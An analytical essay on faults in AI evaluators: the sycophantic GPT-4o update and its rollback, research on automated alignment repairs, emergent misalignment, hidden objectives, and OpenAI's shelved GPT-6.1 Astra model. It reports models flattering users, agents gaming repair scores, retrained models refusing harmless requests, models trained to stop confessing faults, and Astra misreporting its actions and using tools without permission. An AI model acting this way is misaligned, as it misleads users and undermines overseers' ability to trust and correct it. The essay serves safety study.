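OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company makes such an update. Engineers test many small changes separately and then combine them in one model. They first train the model on ideal answers written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

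The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of ChatGPT's memory of the user and of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The resulting model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

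A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had blamed the problem more simply on too much attention to short-term feedback. A New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees gives a similar explanation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). The explanation is plausible, but all of this evidence comes from inside the company. OpenAI called its analysis an early assessment, and neither of its accounts reports training the same model without the user ratings, which would have shown how much the ratings contributed.

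### How a higher weight on approval changes the winner

OpenAI's accounts do not give the weights of the reward signals, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a user asks whether to quit a job and open a café that serves soggy cereal. (Someone did ask the April version about such a café, as a joke, and it replied that the idea "has potential".) One signal scores how sound the answer is and another how much users approve of it, both out of 10. The total reward is

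R = (1 − w) · soundness + w · approval,

where w is the weight on approval.

| Answer | Soundness | Approval | R at w = 0.2 | R at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid: the café will probably fail | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Flattering: the idea is brilliant | 5 | 9 | 5.8 | 7.0 |

Raising w from the lower weight to the higher one puts the flattering answer ahead of the candid one, although nobody has changed their opinion of either answer. The switch happens when w passes 3/7, or about 0.43.

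The example also shows how changes that pass their tests separately can fail together. Suppose three changes each raise the effective weight on approval by 0.1, starting from 0.2. With only one of them, the weight is 0.3 and the candid answer still scores higher, 7.1 to 6.2. With all three, the weight is 0.5 and the flattering answer scores higher.

Training can then turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in behavior. Many developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In theory, the best result of such training gives each answer a probability proportional to

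P₀ · exp(R / β),

where P₀ is the answer's probability before training and β is the strength of the penalty. If the two answers start out equally likely and β is 0.5, the trained model flatters the would-be café owner 4% of the time at the lower weight and 73% of the time at the higher one.

According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), sycophancy increases when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the high-reward answers that the starting model produces. A developer could therefore check for this before training by sampling answers from the starting model and seeing whether the best-rewarded ones are also the most agreeable.

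### Users as evaluators

Someone who asks ChatGPT whether a business plan is sound is using it as an evaluator. By rating the answer, that person also judges the evaluator, much as the plants in Gujarat judged their auditors when they decided whom to hire. In both cases, the party judging the evaluator wants a favorable verdict. The ChatGPT user usually doesn't intend to corrupt anything and may sincerely think the flattering answer is better.

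Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in their human evaluators to look preferable without giving better answers. At first, a user's weakness for praise affects only the rating of one answer. Training on many such ratings makes the model tend to flatter all its users, including those who never rated anything and those who dislike flattery. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so the error affected far more people than those whose ratings caused it.

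People disagree about whether such ratings should be used in training at all. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI defended the signal as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Both points can be right, and a developer could act on both by using the thumbs-down to choose conversations for people to examine, without rewarding the model for every thumbs-up.

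### Why the update passed its tests

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test the model on fixed sets of prompts. The results generally looked good, including on tests of behavior. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, and a model that praises a bad plan can pass those. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers of this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

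The A/B test was a poor check on the training because it relied on much the same evaluator. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. If users tend to reward flattery, a flattering model will do well in both the training and the test. A larger test would only have measured the same preference more precisely. Similarly, rerunning a biased judge makes its average more stable but not more accurate.

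Frequent use is also an unreliable measure of benefit. An earlier month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use caused the outcomes, since unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often. But it is a reason to doubt that more frequent use of a version means it is better for people.

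The only warning came from hands-on testing, in which some expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says that these testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. By their account, the testers had identified the fault but lost the argument about it.

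OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favorable numbers, and it released the update because users in the trial liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The choice was harder than it looks in retrospect, because odd-seeming models are common and relying on qualitative judgments feels risky, as Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, points out. It would help to know how often the testers had felt uneasy about versions that turned out to be fine, but OpenAI's accounts don't include this.

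A sycophancy evaluation would have made the testers' case easier to argue, but OpenAI had none in its release process, although it had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and its published principles discouraged sycophancy. Its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

### Four days to reverse an update

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the new personality but conceded that the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery. Users complained almost immediately, and by Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update.

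Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the flattery. But a new prompt doesn't change the model's weights. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, suggested that sycophancy from fine-tuning becomes embedded in the weights and can't simply be switched off (The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025)). So on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version back first, and paying users got it later on Tuesday.

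No organization can roll back its staff this way. A bank that finds its bonuses have taught advisers to flatter clients can change the bonuses, retrain the advisers or dismiss them, but it can't restore the habits they had a month earlier. OpenAI restored the old behavior for all its users in about a day, without needing the model's cooperation or having to look for new staff. The fault had spread as quickly as the fix because everyone was using copies of one set of weights, whereas a thousand human advisers would probably not all have started flattering their clients on the same day.

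### What a rollback requires

A rollback works only if the organization has a good version to go back to. OpenAI restored an update from late March known as GG, which it described as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding, so OpenAI kept GG.

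An operator who restores a saved version gets all of its traits, good and bad, and can't restore just one. Rollback also doesn't change the training process, so the flattery would probably have returned if OpenAI had trained its next update with the same rewards.

Someone also has to notice the fault before a rollback. The April version's sycophancy was so obvious that users mocked it within a day. Milder sycophancy had attracted less attention, although in March Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. OpenAI was not then searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. An AI evaluator that approved slightly too many grant applications might go unnoticed for much longer, because successful applicants seldom complain.

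Restoring the weights does not reverse what people did on the model's advice, such as resigning from a job, or repair the harm from a mental health crisis. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having such crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to the hospital and three died. These cases should not all be attributed to the April update, which lasted only a few days, and the investigation could not show how many would have happened with a less agreeable model.

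### New release tests and the evidence on them

In May 2025 OpenAI announced several changes to its release process:

- It would add sycophancy evaluations to the tests before release.
- Problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality could block a release, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good.
- Hands-on testing would count for more in the final decision, and some updates would first go to volunteers for an additional round of testing.
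- The company would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The most important change is letting testers' objections block a release, because it addresses the decision that went wrong in April. The other changes would have given OpenAI better evidence, but the company could still have let users' approval override that evidence.

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less sycophantic by OpenAI's measurements. *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes the company's results. The sycophancy score on a fixed set of prompts fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, and in early trials with real users, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. The commentary also objects that pressure against obvious flattery may teach a model to flatter in ways that people don't notice, which could be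 more dangerous in the long run.

OpenAI later extended its tests to emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October 3 update, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts, reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. OpenAI used language models to grade answers in the accompanying safety evaluations, so AI evaluators now help to check a successor of the model whose training users' ratings had distorted. Those graders may make consistent errors of their own.

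Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with Common Sense Media, concluded that GPT-5 detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o but missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. The laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that GPT-5 did much better in simulated crises but still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

These results are good evidence that the newer model was safer in the situations tested, but weaker evidence that the new release rules worked, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways. None of these reports describes a more direct test of the rules, which would be an update that users preferred in a trial but that OpenAI held back because its testers objected.

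### Objections to replacing GPT-4o

Some users preferred GPT-4o to the safer GPT-5. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, it stopped offering GPT-4o in ChatGPT without a notice period, as Willison pointed out at the time. Users complained that the new model had forgotten their rapport and couldn't follow the private language they had developed with GPT-4o (*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026)). Altman soon promised to bring GPT-4o back. By August 12 it was available to all paying users, and he said they would get "plenty of notice" before any future removal (VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*).

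*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English #Keep4o posts from those days. About 13% described depending on the model for work or similar tasks, and about 27% described an emotional attachment to it. One person who used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business called its sudden loss a huge blow. Others wrote about losing a friend.

Some of the anger was about how OpenAI made the change. Of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 also made claims about users' rights, compared with about 15% of posts with little or no language about losing a choice. The sample is small and the link may not be causal, but giving users notice and keeping both models available for a while seems an easy way to avoid part of the conflict.

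The protest continued for months. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or their relationship with the model, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. Wu classified the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of that model, so any systematic errors it made affect these percentages. Both studies looked only at people who used the movement's hashtag, so they can't show how common these views were among all users.

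It is hard to know how much weight these objections deserve. People who had built their work around GPT-4o had serious difficulty finding new methods, even if GPT-5 was better on average. But affection for a model is weak evidence that it is good for its users, since people are likely to grow fond of a sycophantic model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. The people affected by the fault may then resist turnover, much as a plant in Gujarat might have objected to losing a lenient auditor.

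OpenAI responded partly by making its newer models more like the old one. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and he linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI (2026) says feedback about GPT-4o directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust qualities such as warmth and enthusiasm. Giving people a choice of tone is reasonable, and a warm answer can still be candid. But users' approval was again influencing the model's behavior, this time through product decisions, so removing thumbs-up ratings from the reward would not by itself remove that influence.

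OpenAI announced on January 29, 2026, that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. If that figure includes free users, who could not select GPT-4o, the share was higher among users who could. Fifteen days was rather short for the "plenty of notice" that Altman had promised. Some business customers could keep using the model inside customized versions of ChatGPT until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. In May, OpenAI gave 30 days' notice before retiring GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice for o3 (OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*).

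Developers who use OpenAI's models in their own software can pin a dated version of GPT-4o, but the newest, as Wu notes, is from November 2024. OpenAI never released a dated version of the later GPT-4o that many users wanted to keep, and in February 2026 it withdrew the version it had kept updating to match ChatGPT. Outside researchers therefore can't rerun the April update, or the version that replaced it, to measure how sycophantic each was. Only OpenAI could, if it has kept the weights.

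## Retraining models to remove known faults

Retraining can in principle remove one fault and keep the rest of the new version, which a rollback would discard. But the operator judges the retrained model by tests, and it may pass them because the fault is gone or because it now behaves well only on cases that resemble the tests. For example, an AI judge trained to ignore the names of ten famous universities may still favor other famous universities.

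### An automated search for repairs

The strongest evidence that retraining works comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten faults:

- agreeing with a user's false belief (sycophancy)
- obeying a harmful request in disguise (a jailbreak)
- following instructions hidden in a document (prompt injection)
- seeking power
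- stating known falsehoods under pressure (deception)
- making claims that a source does not support (hallucination)
- stereotyping people by group
- disclosing private information
- exploiting a flawed measure of success (reward hacking)
- concealing uncertainty

For each fault, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a way to train the fault out of a small, openly available model that showed it. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method and described it in writing before seeing any result. A monitor that also ran on Claude Opus 4.8 checked the code. Each round of training took about 30 minutes on one chip, and separate software scored the result. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours. The rules barred them from using test questions or copying answers from a stronger model.

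The winning method for deception is an example of such a repair. The small model correctly answers Canberra when asked for the capital of Australia, but goes along with the error when asked to continue a document that names Sydney. The method trained the model to give its own plain answer in both situations. That alone might have taught it to contradict every document, so the agent added training pairs modeled on a paired test, in which two documents differed only in whether one statement was true. The model had to correct the false version and continue the true one.

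Chen and colleagues scored each fault on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark they calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed:

share closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before).

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 on a benchmark has closed half the gap to 1. The overall score is the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which favors models that improve evenly across them. Closing 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another gives 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 50%. If a model doesn't improve at all on one of the benchmarks, its overall score is zero.

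For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents had never worked on. Most repairs also held up in Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke the fault and a judge rates the worst behavior from 1 (safe) to 10. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results are good evidence that the training did more than teach the models to pass particular tests.

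Retraining reduced prompt injection much more than deception. In three-turn audits, the chosen method lowered the prompt injection score from 8.7 to 2.1, but the deception score only from 7.5 to about 5.7. The best deception methods had closed more than 80% of the gap on the benchmarks, yet the audit score moved less than 30% of the way to 1. A method from the middle of the deception ranking did as well in the audits as the top-ranked one. This may be because the later gains were specific to the benchmarks, though Chen and colleagues point out that such small models may also have reached their limit.

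### Comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had at least a year's experience in AI safety research and had published on at least one of the faults. These researchers had up to eight hours per idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For deception, Anthropic reports that the best automated method closed 85% of the gap and the best human idea closed 20%.

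The comparison favored the agents because they could test a method, see its score and revise it, while the people submitted a proposal and never learned how it did. The automated result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck raised it somewhat. The best human and automated ideas for deception both centered on training the model toward its own honest answers. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, and the experiment is better evidence of the value of many low-effort trials than of who has better ideas.

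The researchers found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score through random variation between runs. One such rerun reached the top three in its ranking.

### Side effects of the repairs

A method failed the check for side effects only if the repaired model's 95% confidence interval on a test of knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following lay entirely below the original model's. With a few hundred questions per test, a score could drop by about 11 points without the method failing. Instruction-following got worse for all ten repairs, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. None of these drops was significant on its own, but if training had no effect on this ability, all ten scores would drop by chance only about once in a thousand times, or somewhat more often because several repairs started from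 the same model. The damage is probably real, and it would matter for an AI evaluator that has to follow a marking scheme.

An earlier blog post on the work had a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and stated that the chosen methods preserved general capability, whereas the paper states that they "largely" preserve it.

Another side effect was that retrained models refused more harmless requests. In a further experiment, twelve agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of harmful behavior at once in a larger model, GLM-4-32B. The highest-scoring version reached 48.0 on a combined measure of improvement, but the researchers rejected it because it refused harmless requests more often than the original model did. The best version that passed every check scored 21.6. Of the 73 rejected versions, 69 refused too readily. A human examiner who is penalized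 only for wrongful approvals can likewise avoid penalties by refusing more often.

Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when the agents work on a single benchmark. One team closed 70.9% of the gap on a prompt-injection benchmark, but its method closed only 2.0% of the gap on a second benchmark for the same fault and made the model worse on a third. Three teams working on jailbreaks each improved the model on their own benchmark, but the average change on three other benchmarks was close to zero. If an operator retrains a judge on one test, a better score on that test is therefore very weak evidence that the fault has been fixed.

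### Faults that nobody can score

All of these repairs required someone to have already defined the fault and built tests for it. So did the repairs in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), which used an earlier repair agent against sycophancy, political bias and a type of jailbreak. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to work that is hard to supervise. They did not test whether the repairs survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, and they measured too few abilities to rule out other damage.

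*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers what might happen without good tests. Much research on making models safe involves tasks with no clear measure of success. If automated researchers make systematic mistakes in these tasks and neither people nor other agents notice, the results can look convincing and the developer will wrongly believe the next model is safe. This would be worse than a repair that visibly fails, because nobody would look for another repair.

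In Chen and colleagues' most ambitious experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, that version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the fully trained model that Anthropic released. This is impressive for so little data, but Sonnet had spent 60 hours choosing data that improved scores in Petri audits, and the 65% is also a Petri score. A score from an evaluator not used in the search would have been stronger evidence.

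### How an evaluator's errors enter a model

Retraining can also create faults, because the model learns from whatever the evaluator rewards. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases. The model also exploited the other five, so it had apparently learned a general aim of pleasing reward models.

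Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three had access to its weights and training data. They searched the data, tried to provoke revealing behavior, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features people can try to interpret. All three found the hidden aim. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not. One team's failure is weak evidence, but most customers of a hosted AI evaluator have no more access than that team had.

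Bad training can also affect a model's behavior far beyond the subject of the training. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material.

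Researchers at OpenAI found the same effect with other kinds of bad advice (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). After they trained GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice, it suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked how to make money quickly. The researchers also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model received only scores, with no bad examples to copy, but it still became broadly misaligned.

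Wang and colleagues think that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, including malicious ones. In their view, training on bad advice strengthens a character that would give such advice, so the model also takes on that character's other behavior. They found an internal feature that responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in ordinary GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced them. This is better evidence than a correlation, although several other features, many related to sarcasm, had similar effects.

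Wang and colleagues used a deliberately wrong grader for o3-mini. An ordinary reward model that makes occasional mistakes may do less damage. When they mixed good and bad examples in a fixed set of training data, broad misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. But in a more realistic case, models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, even though they scored 0% on the main test of misalignment.

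### Reversing emergent misalignment

Wang and colleagues reversed most of the misalignment in a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code by training it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice instead reduced them to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

Retraining on health advice, a subject unrelated to the original fault, removed most of the malicious answers, but at the end of retraining that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. An operator who tested only general conversation would have considered both models repaired. A broader set of tests also found that some misaligned behavior had not returned to its original level after 180 steps.

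In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) question how much such rapid recoveries show. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to cure the model, and the second round of risky advice hardly affected it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the apparent cure largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again.

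This experiment shows how easily a repair can depend on an irrelevant feature of the training data, but it used one model and eight test questions, and it does not show that length explains GPT-4o's recovery. Eight questions are rather few because emergent misalignment is broad but uneven across questions, as *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes.

Preventing a fault during training may be easier than removing it afterwards. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models trained on insecure code for 40 steps became misaligned, but stopping at step 8 preserved the new skill without the misalignment. In some other cases, avoiding misalignment meant stopping when the model had made only 75% to 87% of its progress on the task. A developer can know when to stop only by testing for misalignment during training.

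### Keeping checks out of training

Training a model against a monitor can remove the visible sign of a fault without changing the behavior. A model's own admissions are one such sign. *AuditBench* (2026) is a collection of models with 14 planted behaviors, ranging from flattery to secret political loyalties. After the researchers trained these models not to confess, the models confessed less often, even in response to prompts that were not in the training. A retrained evaluator's statement that it no longer favors famous universities is therefore poor evidence that it has stopped favoring them.

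In September 2026 OpenAI said that it keeps the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, from automated graders during reinforcement learning. The graders cannot reward reasoning for looking innocent, so people and monitoring software can still learn something from it. The protection is probably incomplete, because rewards for the final answer change the same weights that produce the reasoning. The developer also gives up a signal that could correct some faults during training.

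A developer could likewise reserve a measure of the model's internal activity for checking. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the feature linked to questionable characters became more active even when only 5% of the training data was bad and the ordinary test still showed no misalignment. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Such a measure could give an early warning, but it would become less reliable if the developer started to reward low activity in that feature.

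### How to test a repair

Suppose an operator finds that an AI judge of grant applications favors well-known universities and retrains it on pairs of applications that differ only in the university's name. The table gives invented results for two retrained versions. The approval gap is the percentage-point difference in approval rates between applications with the sign of prestige and those without it.

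| Test | Old judge | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gap, names used in training | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Approval gap, other university names | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Approval gap, famous referee instead of famous university | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Sound applications rejected | 8% | 8% | 15% |

Versions A and B both pass the first test, but neither is a satisfactory repair. Version A has learned to ignore certain names but still favors prestige. Version B no longer favors prestige but rejects almost twice as many sound applications.

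The operator therefore needs test cases that were not used in training and that show the fault in a different form, such as the famous referee. It should also use separate cases for choosing between versions and for the final test. Suppose it scores 150 versions on 200 cases each, and every version has a true accuracy of 70%. If the errors are independent, the best-scoring version will appear eight or nine points better than it is, by luck. A final test on fresh cases removes this bias, provided the operator does not choose again after seeing the result.

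The final test also needs an evaluator that had no role in training. If the same AI judge supplies both the rewards and the final scores, any fault it consistently mistakes for an improvement will be rewarded in training and then raise the final score. OpenAI had a similar problem with the GPT-4o update, when users' approval served as both reward and test. Using a judge from another company is better than reusing the same one, but the two may share mistakes. People should therefore check at least a random sample of the verdicts without knowing which version gave them.

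To look for new faults, the operator should decide how much worse a result may get, then repeat the tests that the old version passed. Finding no significant drop is not enough to rule out new faults, as the instruction-following scores in Chen and colleagues' experiment showed. If accuracy is about 70%, measuring a change to within 3 points takes about 1,800 cases for each version when the two versions judge different cases. If both judge the same cases and only 10% of the results change, about 430 are enough. The operator should include cases where the right verdict is the opposite of what the repair encourages, since these reveal a judge that has merely become stricter or more contrary.

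Passing all of this gives assurance only for cases like those in the test. Later training can also undo a repair, so the operator should keep the test and rerun it on every new version.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and successors that inherit weights

OpenAI had planned to introduce GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, the model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra, did complex jobs on its own and was less likely to give up. But in internal tests it sometimes misled users about what it had done, and it used outside tools and services without asking, even when that could be risky.

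On September 28 OpenAI said it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying there is "a trade-off" in anything regarding safety and alignment. A model that asks permission at every step gets little done, but one that never asks will sometimes exceed its authority. Training that rewards finished work could push a model toward overstepping, but OpenAI was still investigating the cause.

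Unlike the GPT-4o update, this model did not reach the public before OpenAI acted on the fault. The reports do not describe the tests in detail or show how often the model misreported its actions, so outsiders cannot tell how far it fell short or whether OpenAI applied a stricter standard than before.

Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will reuse the shelved model's base model for later versions of GPT-6 and apply reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behavior. Digital Trends reports more cautiously that OpenAI hopes to reuse the base model. A base model is the product of the first and largest stage of training, before the developer shapes it into an assistant.

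When an audit firm replaces a partner, the new partner has different habits and will probably make different mistakes. An AI evaluator built on the same base model as its predecessor starts with most of what the predecessor learned, and whether that includes the fault depends on where the fault arose. If the later training of GPT-6.1 Astra caused the deception, going back to the base model removes it, and a better reward may keep it from returning. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi's work on reward models gives some support for this approach, since their language models often recovered from a bad early reward only after a restart from the original version.

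If the tendency was already present in the base model, new rewards have to suppress it, and the developer faces the same question as after any other repair. This is a real possibility under Wang and colleagues' explanation of emergent misalignment, in which the model learns malicious characters in the first stage of training and later training can strengthen or weaken them. OpenAI could check this by running the same tests on saved versions from each stage, although a base model is harder to test for honesty because it does not answer like an assistant.

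An organization cannot tell from a new version number how much its AI evaluator has changed. The new version may differ enough that earlier test results no longer apply, yet still have the faults that prompted the replacement. The organization then has to test it as thoroughly as an entirely new model, starting with the old faults.
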